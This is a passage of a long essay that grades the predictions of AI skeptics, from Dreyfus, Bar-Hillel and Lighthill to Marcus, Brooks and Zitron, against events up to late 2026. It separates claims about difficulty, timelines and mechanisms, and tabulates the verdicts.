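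His possibility claim is harder to pin down because he worded it in three ways. He first writes that the slowdown suggests the boundary of what computers can do "may be near", and twenty pages later that it suggests the boundary "is near". Between those pages, he says only that a boundary exists, "near or far off". A scorer should record all three versions. Deep Blue and later systems have refuted the first two, but the third has not been tested because it gives no date or location for the boundary.

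All three concern only digital computers. Dreyfus accepted that a different kind of machine might be intelligent, since the brain is one. He also conceded that a digital computer could in principle simulate the physics of a brain, but he thought this useless in practice because nobody knew the equations and the calculation would take too long.

### Chess and the game against Mac Hack

Dreyfus did lose a chess game to a computer, but he had not said, as people often remember, that computers would never play chess. In 1967, Seymour Papert arranged for him to play Mac Hack, a program that Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT, and it beat him soundly. SIGART, a newsletter for AI researchers, reprinted the game. Its only comment was a phrase from Dreyfus's 1965 paper, "no chess program can play even amateur chess".

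Dreyfus complained that his sentence about chess programs stated a fact and was not a prediction, and he was right. The sentence ends with a joke about Simon's deadline, that the world championship was "only two years away". The fact was roughly accurate too, though elsewhere in the same paper he mentioned an IBM program that had played two "passable amateur games" in 1957. He also described how a ten-year-old novice had beaten Newell, Shaw and Simon's program in 1960. *The New Yorker* and other magazines repeated this story about one unfinished program as a verdict on the whole field.

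But Dreyfus did make forecasts about chess in his 1965 paper. He wrote that because programs must ignore some possible moves, people would always be able to win some games that machines could not. He immediately added that for chess this was only a practical objection, since a machine could in principle calculate everything. People stopped winning serious games against the best programs about twenty years ago.

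The popular version of the story is fairer after Dreyfus's 1972 book than it was in 1967. In the book he called himself "a rank amateur" and wrote that Mac Hack seemed to have "reached a point of saturation". It had lost every tournament game for two years, which he said was just what one would expect given the limitations of digital computers. That explanation implied that chess programs would not get much better, and it was wrong. The program Belle reached master strength in 1983, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match in 1997.

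One of Dreyfus's chess predictions was excellent. He wrote in 1965 that a player who could call on a machine to count out the alternatives "would be a formidable opponent". Kasparov played the first prominent match of this kind in 1998, and for some years a person with a computer could beat a person or a computer playing alone. Today's programs are so strong that the person adds very little.

### Papert's reply

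Papert's 1968 rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, is rude, but it separates Dreyfus's claims more carefully than most later accounts do. Papert distinguished three claims: that computers have some limit, that AI research had stagnated, and that the limit lay just beyond what programs could already do. He thought Dreyfus slid from one to another.

Papert answered the claim about a limit by arguing that Dreyfus was comparing machines with an imaginary person. In Dreyfus's example of betting on horses, a machine that ignored some factors might miss the decisive one, such as a horse's allergy to goldenrod. Papert replied that any real person misses such things too, and he called the comparison the "superhuman human fallacy".

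Papert answered the claim about stagnation by pointing out that Dreyfus never said how to measure progress, and that most of the programs he discussed came from a 1963 anthology of early papers. Papert compared AI to aviation, where the pioneers built and flew whole aeroplanes but later engineers worked on one technical problem at a time. He argued that an outsider who looks only for finished machines will mistake this for a standstill. The argument is reasonable, though it could also be used to defend a field that really was stuck.

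His best argument was that even if the programs of the 1960s had failed because the task was too big for the computer, a machine with "a thousand or a million times as much capacity" might have managed it. Dreyfus never considered this. Today's models run on machines with far more than a million times the capacity of those of 1968, and most researchers think the extra computing power was essential.

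Papert also answered Dreyfus's argument that, because the meaning of each word depends on the others, a computer would have to settle every word before it could settle any. He replied that the same could be said of the equations x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. Each number depends on the other, yet a schoolchild can solve for both together (they are 100 and 1). Language models handle words in a similar way, adjusting their representation of each word using the words around it.

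Papert also found plain errors. Dreyfus had written that a checkers program could explore all possibilities to a depth of "as many as twenty moves". With only five legal moves per turn, that would mean about 95 trillion sequences. Dreyfus had also quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener saying that chess machines could match textbook play into the middle game, but left out the next sentence, in which Wiener said the machines would "commit absurdities" when they went wrong. Dreyfus repeated the shortened quotation in 1972.

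Papert's own record is mixed. He dismissed as romantics the people who expected intelligence to emerge from machines that were randomly connected, self-organising or "merely unintelligible". Today's leading models start with random connections, organise themselves through training, and are still largely unintelligible to the people who build them. He also underestimated how hard it would be to give machines ordinary physical skills. Dreyfus had said that the outlook for a ping-pong robot was "not very promising", and Papert replied that engineers could build one by miniaturising military technology. In 2024 a robot from Google DeepMind beat all the beginners it played and lost to all the advanced players, so Dreyfus was wrong if he meant that it couldn't be done.

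### Bar-Hillel and the box in the pen

Bar-Hillel's 1960 argument, which Dreyfus quotes at length, rests on a short example. John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Any reader immediately picks the enclosure, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing tool. Grammar doesn't settle which meaning is right, so the translator needs to know how big things are.

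Bar-Hillel concluded that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work out the right meaning. A programmer could add a special rule for this sentence, but the rule would fail on the next example. He called the idea of giving the computer an encyclopedia "utterly chimerical" because the number of facts people know is in some sense infinite. He described his argument as an "almost full-fledged demonstration" that fully automatic high-quality translation was unattainable, "not only in the near future but altogether".

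It contains at least four claims:

- **Translation requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar.** This difficulty claim was true, and it explains why the early systems failed.
- **No program will ever pick the right "pen".** This is false. Current language models choose the enclosure.
- **Fully automatic high-quality translation is impossible.** This is false for ordinary prose in widely used languages, where machines now produce good translations with no human help. It is still arguable if "high-quality" means consistently matching a skilled translator of novels or contracts.
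- **Machines that can't learn "in a sophisticated sense" will never consistently translate well.** This mechanism claim has held up, since the systems that now translate well did learn.

Bar-Hillel's sentence is famous, so a model that gets it right may have seen the answer. He himself judged a fix by whether it would also work on the next example. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of new sentences of the same general kind, in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. By 2019 the best systems got more than 90% right. Some of them may have exploited patterns in the wording, but today's models also handle sentences that people invent on the spot.

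Bar-Hillel saw that machines lacked everyday knowledge, but he wrongly assumed that somebody would have to write the facts down and that a machine would have to search the list. A model trained on millions of sentences about boxes, toys and pens learns their sizes without anyone listing them.

Bar-Hillel was also too optimistic once. After mocking a forecast that a machine would read a whole page at a glance by 1959, he repeated the best estimates he knew, which put a "reliable and versatile print reader" about five years away. Dreyfus noted in 1965 that the five years had passed and no such reader existed. In 1976, about a decade late, Ray Kurzweil's company introduced one that could handle many typefaces.

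### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

Lighthill reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council. He said most researchers admitted to disappointment with the previous 25 years, and he gave one general cause, the combinatorial explosion. A program that searches through possibilities may work well on a small problem, but the number of combinations multiplies as the problem grows. In chess, with about 30 legal moves per position, there are about 900 possible sequences of two moves and 729 million of six.

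Lighthill concluded in his report that programs did well only when their designers supplied detailed knowledge of a narrow subject. He divided the field into advanced automation, the use of computers to study the brain, and a "bridge" between the two, which mostly meant building robots with general abilities. He expected the first two to prosper separately, each closer to its own neighbouring sciences, and doubted that the bridge had a future. In a televised debate in 1973, he argued against three AI researchers that the general-purpose robot was a mirage. British AI research lost much of its funding after the report.

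John McCarthy, one of Lighthill's opponents that evening, replied that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. He was right, and much of their work on heuristics was an attempt to control it, but they hadn't solved it. Lighthill's diagnosis was sound as a claim about difficulty.

The claim that only detailed human knowledge of a narrow subject could control the combinatorial explosion held for a long time. It fits the commercial "expert systems" of the 1980s, which used rules collected from specialists. AlphaZero refuted it for board games in 2017. It learned from its own games which moves were worth examining, so it needed to search far fewer positions than Deep Blue.

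Lighthill's forecast about the structure of the field seemed right in the 1980s but seems wrong now. The companies that spend the most on AI concentrate on general-purpose models, which they then apply to automation, science and nearly everything else. His view of robots has held up better, since no robot yet does the full range of work that a competent housekeeper does.

### The verdict of 2014

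*AI prediction case study 2*, an online version of Armstrong and colleagues' analysis, explains Dreyfus's "partial vindication". They call his predictions "astoundingly prescient" for 1965 and say he was often right for the right reasons, for example about ambiguity. They find this more impressive because he was an outsider whom a sensible reader at the time would have had little reason to believe. In their view, he erred mainly by pushing his claims to extremes. By the time they wrote, computers could beat everyone at chess, translate most passages understandably, and win the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, whose clues are full of wordplay.

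Their verdict seems right, but two details need correcting. To show how extreme Dreyfus was, they quote him saying that researchers could do "nothing directly" towards building intelligent machines, and should think in the long run of "non-digital automata". They leave out the start of his sentence, which limits the claim to the case where such machines must be entirely different from digital computers, as Claude Shannon suggests. The condition doesn't excuse Dreyfus, whose summary says without any "if" that significant developments "must await computers of an entirely different sort". He also overstated Shannon's view, since Shannon wrote only that such problems *may* require a different type of computer.

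They also list his distrust of heuristics among his small mistakes. But Dreyfus noted that in every comparison made so far, programs without heuristics had done at least as well as programs with them. Deep Blue later showed that this was a good hint for chess.

It makes sense to compare any skeptic with a baseline that says "nothing will happen", because a forecaster who always predicts failure will look brilliant whenever progress is slow. Dreyfus did better than this baseline in 1965, although one commenter on the case study objected that he teaches us nothing because he answered "never" to every question. He predicted progress in two of his four areas, explained why the others would be harder, and foresaw the strength of a chess player with a computer. He did less well against the baseline in 1972, when he expected chess programs to stay weak.

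### The same claims at three dates

A judge in 1975 would have graded all three skeptics more favorably than one in 2026. The table grades their main claims as a fair judge might have at each date. "Standing" means that nothing had yet refuted a claim that machines would never do something.

| Claim | About 1975 | 2014 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus: ambiguity, context and pattern recognition are the hard parts | True | True | True of the following decades; machines now handle much of it |
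| Dreyfus: early success gives way to stalling | True, except in chess | True of several periods | False as a description of the present |
| Dreyfus: hand-written rules won't capture everyday understanding | Plausible | Probably true | True so far |
| Dreyfus: progress in the hard areas needs non-digital machines | Standing | False for chess, doubtful for language | False |
| Dreyfus: the boundary is near | Plausible | False | False |
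| Bar-Hillel: no program will choose the right "pen" | Standing | Standing | False |
| Bar-Hillel: fully automatic high-quality translation is impossible | Standing | Standing | False for ordinary prose, disputed for the hardest texts |
| Bar-Hillel: good translation requires machines that learn | Untested | Well supported | True so far |
| Lighthill: search alone drowns in combinations | True | True | True |
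| Lighthill: the general-purpose robot is a mirage | Standing | Standing | Standing |

The skeptics' claims about what was hard held up almost unchanged for fifty years, as did Lighthill's point about search. Their arguments against hand-written rules grew stronger as rival methods succeeded. Nearly all the claims that later evidence undermined contained "no program", "impossible" or "must await", and much of that evidence came after 2014. Bar-Hillel fared worst. His "pen" sentence went unsolved for more than fifty years, and then systems that learned from text solved it within a few years.

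The date of the 2014 verdict also affects how to read it. Armstrong and colleagues could already refute Dreyfus on chess, but for language they had to rely on rough translations and a quiz show. One could still reasonably defend him on language in 2014, but anyone doing so in 2026 would have to explain away machines that write essays, follow jokes and find mathematical proofs.

### Two readings of deep learning

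Most of those machines use deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large numbers of examples. Dreyfus's admirers and critics both cite its success as evidence for their view.

Hubert Dreyfus's admirers say that the success of neural networks vindicates him. He attacked the idea that intelligence consists of explicit facts and rules, and the field made its greatest progress after it stopped trying to write them down. In a 1965 table, he wrote that people learn non-formal activities from clear examples instead of rules, which is roughly how neural networks learn them. He also wrote that the only way to make a computer understand language was "to program it to learn about the world". In a later essay, he and his brother contrasted a school of AI that took problem solving as its model of intelligence and relied on logic with the school that eventually won, which simulated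 neurons and relied on learning and statistics.

Dreyfus's critics answer that neural networks run on ordinary digital chips. These networks work by exact operations on separate numbers, which he said could not produce this kind of behaviour. He wrote that the digital computer "by definition" lacks tolerance for ambiguity. He also considered learning, the approach researchers eventually took, but rejected it because he thought learning a language already requires the human abilities that computers lack.

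Each side is right about one of two claims Dreyfus made. His claim that rules written by programmers won't capture everyday understanding has held up so far, but his claim that digital computers can't do these things was false. The two were easy to confuse in 1965 because nearly every AI program was then a set of rules running on a digital computer. A defender can reply that Dreyfus meant rules about the world, not the arithmetic inside a chip. That reading fits some passages, but not his call for "non-digital automata".

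Other admirers now cite Dreyfus because they think current AI is failing. Stager and Martinez write that this rediscovery of Dreyfus "has the tone of a conspiracy theory", in which the truth was there all along. These admirers can't also use the success of deep learning as evidence that he was right.

In his 1972 book, Dreyfus added the claim that human intelligence depends on having a body with needs, which neither reading settles. Language models have no bodies, yet they do much that Dreyfus thought required one. But machines are still weakest at physical work that people find easy, so a narrower version of the claim, about skilled movement in ordinary surroundings, remains open.

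## Recent skeptics: Marcus, Brooks and Zitron

Computers failed on Bar-Hillel's sentence about the pen for more than fifty years. Gary Marcus has published many similar problems that need only a little common sense, and new language models have usually solved most of them within a few years. Marcus, Rodney Brooks and the technology writer Ed Zitron are among the skeptics quoted most often in current arguments about AI, and all three have made many claims that a scorer can check.

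Marcus writes mostly about what language models lack, Brooks about how soon robots and driverless cars will arrive, and Zitron about whether AI companies can make money. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus complained that a journalist's account of AI skeptics had focused almost exclusively on him. He and Brooks aren't fully independent, though, since both helped found the robotics company Robust.AI in 2019.

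### Marcus's lists of problems

In January 2020 Marcus published a set of easy problems that GPT-2, a language model OpenAI had released the year before, got wrong. One asked how many frogs are on a log if it starts with six, two leave and three join, and GPT-2 answered seventeen. Marcus concluded that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. GPT-3 solved most of the problems. He then listed 15 that GPT-3 got wrong, and concluded that more data makes a model more fluent but does not produce "trustworthy intelligence". GPT-4, released in 2023, solved most of those too.

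Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, tells this history in *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* (2025). He adds that Marcus had just asked the free version of ChatGPT another series of questions, found mistakes, and criticised limits that newer models had already overcome.

Each list was right that the model available at the time failed these problems. It also implied that bigger models of the same kind would keep failing them, which was false for most of the problems. Marcus cares most about a broader claim, that the models lack something general that solving particular problems doesn't supply.

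Marcus defended this broader claim against Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander had cited the lists as evidence that later versions quickly fix a model's flaws. In a reply quoted in the blog's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Marcus accepted that a correct answer had become more likely on any given example, but he saw "no reason whatsoever" to think that the underlying problem had gone away. According to the blog's *Open Thread 228*, he also objected to Alexander's use of the word "proves" to describe how Marcus reasoned from GPT's performance.

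Marcus's reply is reasonable up to a point. Bar-Hillel had also said that the real test of a fix is the next example. But if Marcus answers every solved list with a harder one and draws the same conclusion, no result can count against him. A scorer could instead keep the difficulty fixed by having someone else write new problems at the level of the 2020 list and giving them to current models. Those models would solve nearly all of them. GPT-2's successors gained whatever it lacked at that level by the route Marcus had advised against.

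### "Deep learning is hitting a wall"

Marcus used this phrase as the title of an essay in the magazine *Nautilus* in March 2022. ChatGPT appeared that November and GPT-4 the following March. If the title means that deep learning systems would soon stop improving, it is one of his clearest misses. The systems that won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad are deep neural networks, and so is Claude, which Alpöge used to find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

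Marcus's defenders read the title more narrowly. They take the wall to be a lack of reliability, especially in unfamiliar situations, that more data and computing power won't remove. Fortune's *Gary Marcus* page lists a February 2025 article of his whose title includes the words "pure scaling has failed to produce AGI". Scaling means building bigger models with more data and computing power. The statement was true, but it was equally true of every other method, since nobody had produced AGI.

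The narrower reading's claim that more text isn't enough holds up better. AI companies no longer rely on predicting text alone, and much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. But reinforcement learning also trains deep neural networks, so this progress counts against the claim that deep learning was hitting a wall.

### Reliability and hybrid systems

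Marcus's record is strongest on unreliability. Language models still present false statements as facts, as he has said for years, and in 2024 even his critic Habryka gave him full marks for predicting that nobody would find a robust solution to the problem.

How much hallucinations matter depends on the task. Where a computer can check the answer, a model can make many mistakes and still end up with something correct. Luu pointed out in 2024 that AI could already write code "halfway decently" if someone put it in a loop that ran until the code compiled and passed its tests. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean rejects faulty steps. Law and medicine have no equivalent automatic check, so the same error rate matters much more there. Claims that hallucinations are common have held up better than claims that they make the models useless.

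Marcus's proposed remedy is a hybrid, or neurosymbolic, system that would combine a neural network with the explicit symbols and rules of older AI. In a 2020 paper, he also wanted it to have a large store of prior knowledge and internal models of the world. Today's nearest equivalent is an agent, a language model that can run programs, search the web and use other tools. Software called a harness connects the model to its tools and checks the results.

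People disagree about whether agents vindicate Marcus. In a Hacker News discussion reproduced on the site frontpage, one commenter, a former fan of Marcus, argued that agents are exactly the neurosymbolic systems he says he wants, and that he has hardly noticed. Another replied that companies add scaffolding because the language model isn't good enough alone, which is what Marcus had said. YesPress' profile page *Gary Marcus* reports that in April 2026 he called Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, "the single biggest advance in AI since the LLM" (large language model).

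His mechanism claim is really three claims with different verdicts:

- **A neural network with exact tools is more reliable than one without.** This is true for programming and for much of mathematics.
- **Neural networks need such tools to reason well.** The Mathematical Olympiad counts against this. Google DeepMind's silver-medal system of 2024 worked largely in Lean, but its gold-medal system of 2025 wrote its solutions in ordinary language without a formal checker.
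- **The symbolic part will hold the knowledge and models of the world.** This is false so far. In current agents, the neural network supplies most of the knowledge and chooses what to do next, and the tools carry out its instructions.

A fair scorer also has to limit what counts as a hybrid. Every language model runs inside ordinary software, so the prediction that hybrids would win could hardly fail under a loose definition.

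### The predictions for 2025

On 1 January 2025 Marcus published 25 predictions for the year, sorted by confidence. He had learned from the arguments over his seven predictions for 2024, and this time his prediction of modest profits applied to AI models and explicitly excluded chipmakers.

The forecasts Marcus was most sure of did well. Nobody built AGI in 2025, hallucinations continued, and AI replaced far less than a tenth of the workforce. But many of these forecasts were easy to get right because he was predicting that something already true would stay true.

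His forecast that agents would be heavily hyped but "far from reliable", except possibly in very narrow uses, is harder to grade. Programmers took up coding agents in large numbers that year, so the grade depends on whether programming is a narrow use. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, called it a "high impact, but narrow use field", which would make Marcus right, though many programmers would disagree that it is narrow.

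Marcus's riskier forecasts had mixed results. He thought 2025 could well be the year when the valuations of major AI companies started to fall, but OpenAI's rose from $157 billion in late 2024 to $500 billion in October 2025. One of his best forecasts was one he made with low confidence, that generative AI might play an important part in a large cyberattack. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations.

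### The bubble

Marcus has warned since August 2023 that generative AI might be a financial "dud". In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) recalls his reasoning at the time. Because every company was using similar techniques and data, OpenAI would not keep its lead, nobody would have much of a technical moat, price wars would follow, and profits would be hard to make. He argues that these predictions have come true, and he cites a report that one family of Anthropic models cost $10 billion to develop.

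The news of autumn 2026 supports most of these points. On 17 November, Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, ranked OpenAI's best model second to Anthropic's. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, November 2026) put OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the third quarter at $10.9 billion. But the same article reported that OpenAI's revenue had almost tripled in a year, which makes "dud" look like the wrong word. Marcus wrote only that generative AI "might" be a dud, so a scorer can't mark the claim false.

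His claims about when the bubble would burst are easier to check. In September 2025 he called the excitement over a deal between Oracle and OpenAI "peak bubble". Rubin, in *AI Reading List*, records that Marcus published "The AI bubble is all over now, baby blue" on 26 December 2025. According to the list of posts on his site, Marcus (2026) announced on 5 November 2026 that the bubble "may finally have popped". The next day, Marcus (2026) reported the size of the fall in *The markets dropped $2.5 trillion yesterday. What happens next?* On 16 November, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Game over, man* that Oracle's shares had dropped about 61% since his "peak bubble" post, and that Nvidia, which had financed much of the boom, was likely to cut back under an interim chief executive.

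The word "finally" in November 2026 counts against the December 2025 post, because if the bubble popped in November, it was not over eleven months earlier. "Peak bubble" was a good call for Oracle but an early one for Nvidia, which first reached a value of $5 trillion at the end of October 2025. Judging the call by the share that fell furthest makes it look better than it was.

Reuters gives a more cautious picture in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026). The Bank said that share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures despite recent falls, and the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion in bonds during the year. Prices had dropped sharply, but investors were still betting heavily on AI. In early December 2026, it is too soon to mark "the bubble has popped" true. Marcus never said how far prices had to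 fall, or for how long, so his critics and admirers could probably still argue about it in a year.

A crash also wouldn't settle his claims about the technology. As Luu notes, even if OpenAI and Anthropic became worthless, the models they had already built would keep changing how people work.

### 2,218 claims graded by machine

In March 2026, a programmer who posts as davegoldblatt tried to score everything Marcus had claimed on Substack. *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* reports that the project extracted 2,218 testable claims from 474 posts published since May 2022 and scored each against the evidence as of 2 March 2026. Claude and ChatGPT worked separately, and a further step reconciled their results. The main finding was that Marcus is more right than wrong on claims that can be checked, and that his best work is specific and technical.

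Marcus's results vary by subject. According to the discussion on frontpage, the models rated 57% of his 120 claims about hallucinations as supported and 41% of his 63 claims about a bubble as contradicted. The other 43% of the hallucination claims were not necessarily wrong, since they may be open or partly right. The exercise dates from March, eight months before the market fell, and a scorer who repeated it now might grade some of the undated bubble claims differently.

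Readers of the project raised several objections, and davegoldblatt accepted most of them:

- **No person checked the verdicts.** The project invited readers to report mistakes. One replied that this asked them to do the work that its creator should have done.
- **Language models were judging claims about language models.** If Marcus is right that they are unreliable, even the verdicts in his favour are worth less. The programmer had no clean answer to this.
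- **The main scores came without evidence.** Claude graded all 2,218 claims by its own judgement and recorded no sources. ChatGPT did a more cautious cross-check on 164 themes, but against AI companies' own documents, which seldom confirm a critic's complaints.
- **Some "claims" hardly count as claims.** The models marked as supported a remark that a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand.

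The commenters weren't always right either. One questioned the "supported" verdict on a 2023 claim that Level 2 self-driving was nowhere near handling real-world complexity, suggesting that Waymo would disagree. But Level 2 systems need a driver who watches the road, and Waymo's cars have no driver, so Waymo's success doesn't refute the claim. The same commenter objected more convincingly that the models had accepted, without citing anything, that Tesla's name "Autopilot" misleads customers and potentially causes deaths. The programmer replied that evidence exists, including official investigations, but admitted that the dataset shows none of it and amounts to "Claude said so".

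The most serious objection is to the project's scoring of claims one by one. Several commenters complained that Marcus uses true but widely accepted observations, such as that models make mistakes, to support much larger forecasts. Suppose a writer gives ten true observations as reasons for one false forecast of collapse. The writer scores 91% if each claim counts separately, but 0% if only the conclusion counts. One commenter suggested linking claims into chains and giving true claims less weight when they support a false one.

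A scoring method would go too far if it erased the true claims, because a hospital deciding whether to rely on a chatbot needs to know that it makes mistakes, whatever happens to the stock market. A better method would publish both scores and mark which claims are premises and which are conclusions. The programmer seems to agree with much of the criticism, calling Marcus's overall accuracy "a distraction". Marcus's claims related to "deep learning is hitting a wall" did worst against the evidence, and he made them more often as contradictory evidence accumulated.

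### Brooks's dates

Rodney Brooks's record is much easier to score, because he put dates on his predictions in January 2018 and promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050. He expected many things to take longer than companies were promising. For example, he predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027, and he remembers some people taking great offence at his pessimism. In 2025 the share was less than 8.5%.

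In January 2026 Brooks judged that his predictions had held up "pretty well", and that he had been slightly too optimistic overall. He listed things he had missed. He made no prediction about SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times eight years later. He also did not foresee large language models. He had predicted only that a generally accepted "next big thing" in AI would emerge no earlier than 2023 and by 2027, and he admits he was lucky with the date.

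Even that credit is questionable. Brooks's 2018 prediction was about the next big thing "beyond deep learning", and large language models are deep learning. He himself describes them as built on the same sort of networks with many more layers. A strict scorer would leave the prediction open until the end of 2027.

In August 2026 Brooks dropped the long tables from his annual posts. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he judged seven more predictions before their dates had arrived, leaving 19 open. Five of those are marked "not in my lifetime". Calling results early is reasonable for electric cars, whose share would have had to more than triple in a few months. It is a little riskier for the claims about 2028, such as his forecast that no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks before then. He bases this on the lack of any solid demonstration of even one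 such task. He is very probably right, but until the end of 2027 the accurate label is "probably true".

Most of Brooks's dates are "no earlier than" dates, which are wrong only if the event happens sooner. If a city bans human drivers from a large area in 2040, or never does, his "no earlier than 2027" is still correct. He also predicted a ban by 2031, and he says that this prediction is in "grave danger". Only ten of the dates in his tables are "by" dates like this one, which are wrong if the event hasn't happened by then. When he calls himself too optimistic, he usually means that something took far longer than his earliest date, which a count of correct predictions doesn't show.

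### What counts as a driverless taxi

The accuracy of Brooks's claims about self-driving cars depends heavily on definitions. In 2018 he predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, even in a restricted area, before 2032. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in 2024. On an ordinary reading, Brooks was wrong by about eight years.

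He objects that Waymo's cars depend on people, although the promise was cars that drive themselves. Remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or to turn left instead of right. Gig workers earn around $20 for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco showed how much the cars relied on remote staff. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a spike in requests delayed the responses, leaving stopped cars blocking intersections.

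Brooks calls his treatment of such cases "hemming and hawing". When a company delivers something that resembles what it promised but falls short, he counts his later date as accurate. His reading has some basis in 2018 usage, when "self-driving" did suggest a car with no remote driver. But Waymo's remote staff answer questions and give instructions rather than steer, and a 2018 reader shown people riding around San Francisco in cars with nobody at the wheel would probably have said that driverless taxis had arrived. The record should include both Brooks's verdict and that reader's.

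He used a looser test, more favorable to his opponents, for another prediction, that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. In August he agreed to count services like Waymo's, but not Tesla's, which he says still have a human driver on board or in a car behind. Waymo had served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, and he did not expect it to grow fivefold in 2027. The looser test doesn't change the result for this prediction, but if he applied it consistently, he would have to count the 2032 prediction as false.

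Waymo's record in late 2026 partly supports both skeptics and enthusiasts. Its cars stopped using freeways in May because of safety incidents. On 11 November, after several entered a construction closure, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways, and the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) also reports that the cars still gave more than half a million rides a week on city streets. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Brooks was right that driverless taxis would spread slowly and need more help than companies had suggested, but he was too pessimistic about when passengers in one big city could start using them.

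In March 2025 Brooks made five new predictions for the decade to January 2036. They will be harder to grade than his old ones, most of which a stranger could check. Two of the new ones include no number. He says that the dexterity of deployable humanoid robots will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands, and that the rate of human intervention will determine whether driverless taxis make a profit.

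### Zitron and the companies

Ed Zitron argues in his popular newsletter that the AI industry is a financial disaster. Luu graded his predictions in 2026 after seeing a list of failed ones on Reddit and wondering whether its compiler had picked the worst. To avoid that bias, Luu asked ChatGPT for a list that didn't favour right or wrong predictions, read or skimmed the posts it linked to, and dropped the untestable ones. He graded only the predictions that had come due, and concluded that they were generally wrong and that Zitron's reasoning was wrong too.

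In a talk in November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that the big technology companies no longer knew how to grow. According to figures Luu collected, Meta's revenue grew by 22% in 2025, Alphabet's by 15% and Microsoft's by 17%, and all three grew faster in the first half of 2026. The claim about growth described the present and was false. The claim that Meta was dying has no deadline, so a determined defender could still call it open.

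Other predictions had clearer outcomes. Google forecast that its Gemini app would reach 500 million users by the end of 2025. Zitron called the number so unrealistic that Google's chief executive should be fired. Gemini reached 750 million. Zitron also suggested that the company behind Cursor, a programming tool, had no realistic buyer, but it sold for $60 billion. In 2024 he argued that AI would not improve beyond that year's level because hallucinations were already about as rare as they would ever be. Luu marks both the forecast and the reason for it wrong.

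In January 2026, Zitron was still writing that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago". Luu didn't score this claim because it is about the past. But it makes it harder to argue that Zitron was merely early, because he denied progress that had already happened.

The Reddit list also wrongly marked one of Zitron's predictions false. Its compiler said he had predicted that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months, but Luu checked the post and found he had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. It raised the money. Luu left the prediction out because it was almost certain to come true, since OpenAI itself expected to spend more than it earned and would have to find money or fail. The best grade is probably "true, but almost empty", with Zitron's broader claim that OpenAI is doomed listed separately as open. The flat revenue and heavy losses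 that newspapers reported in autumn 2026 make the broader claim more plausible than it looked when OpenAI was growing quickly, but don't prove it.

Luu's grading has weaknesses. ChatGPT chose the sample, one person decided the verdicts, and some verdicts rest on what Zitron implied rather than what he wrote. Luu expects his post to contain errors, and he corrected one after a reader pointed out that a prediction he had linked to GPT-5 was probably about GPT-4.5. His contempt for Zitron's writing is obvious, though he denies having any particular stake in AI companies, and in 2022 he criticised the famous futurists, most of them enthusiasts, just as severely.

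In a Reddit comment that Luu quotes, Zitron says that he takes great pains to know his subjects, and that his thoroughness frustrates people who don't do thorough work. Luu responds by citing the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who checked a spreadsheet in which Zitron had estimated Anthropic's 2025 revenue. The spreadsheet skipped the first ten days of February, counted the first ten days of March twice and treated two months in the autumn as one. Zitron had suspected that something was wrong with Anthropic's figures, but they made sense once these errors were corrected. Neither the errors nor Zitron's comment is much evidence about his individual forecasts. Zitron has also written that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time", though he stood by the prediction he was discussing, and his claims became harder to score after that.

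### The three records by kind of claim

In the table, "public record" means that the verdict comes from comparing the claim with dated events and not from a named scorer.

| Kind | Who | Claim | Verdict in December 2026 | Whose grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Marcus | Language models will be hard to make reliable | True so far | Habryka and Marcus, for 2024; the models used by davegoldblatt support 57% of his hallucination claims |
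| Difficulty | Brooks | Real homes, with their clutter and steps, are hard for robots | True so far | Brooks |
| Timeline | Marcus | No AGI in 2025 | True | Public record |
| Timeline | Marcus | The AI bubble is over (December 2025) | False, or at least early | Public record, including his own later posts |
| Timeline | Brooks | No driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028 | Very probably true | Brooks, 16 months early |
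| Timeline | Brooks | No driverless taxi with free choice of stops in a major US city before 2032 | False on an ordinary reading; standing if remote help disqualifies Waymo | Public record; the second reading follows Brooks's definition |
| Timeline | Brooks | The next big thing "beyond deep learning" will emerge between 2023 and 2027 | Disputed | Brooks says true; a strict reading leaves it open |
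| Timeline | Zitron | Gemini will not reach 500 million users by the end of 2025 | False | Luu |
| Timeline | Zitron | OpenAI will collapse or raise much more money | True, but almost empty | Luu left it out; a Reddit critic marked it false |
| Mechanism | Marcus | Bigger models of the same kind won't solve his problem lists | False for most problems | Todd |
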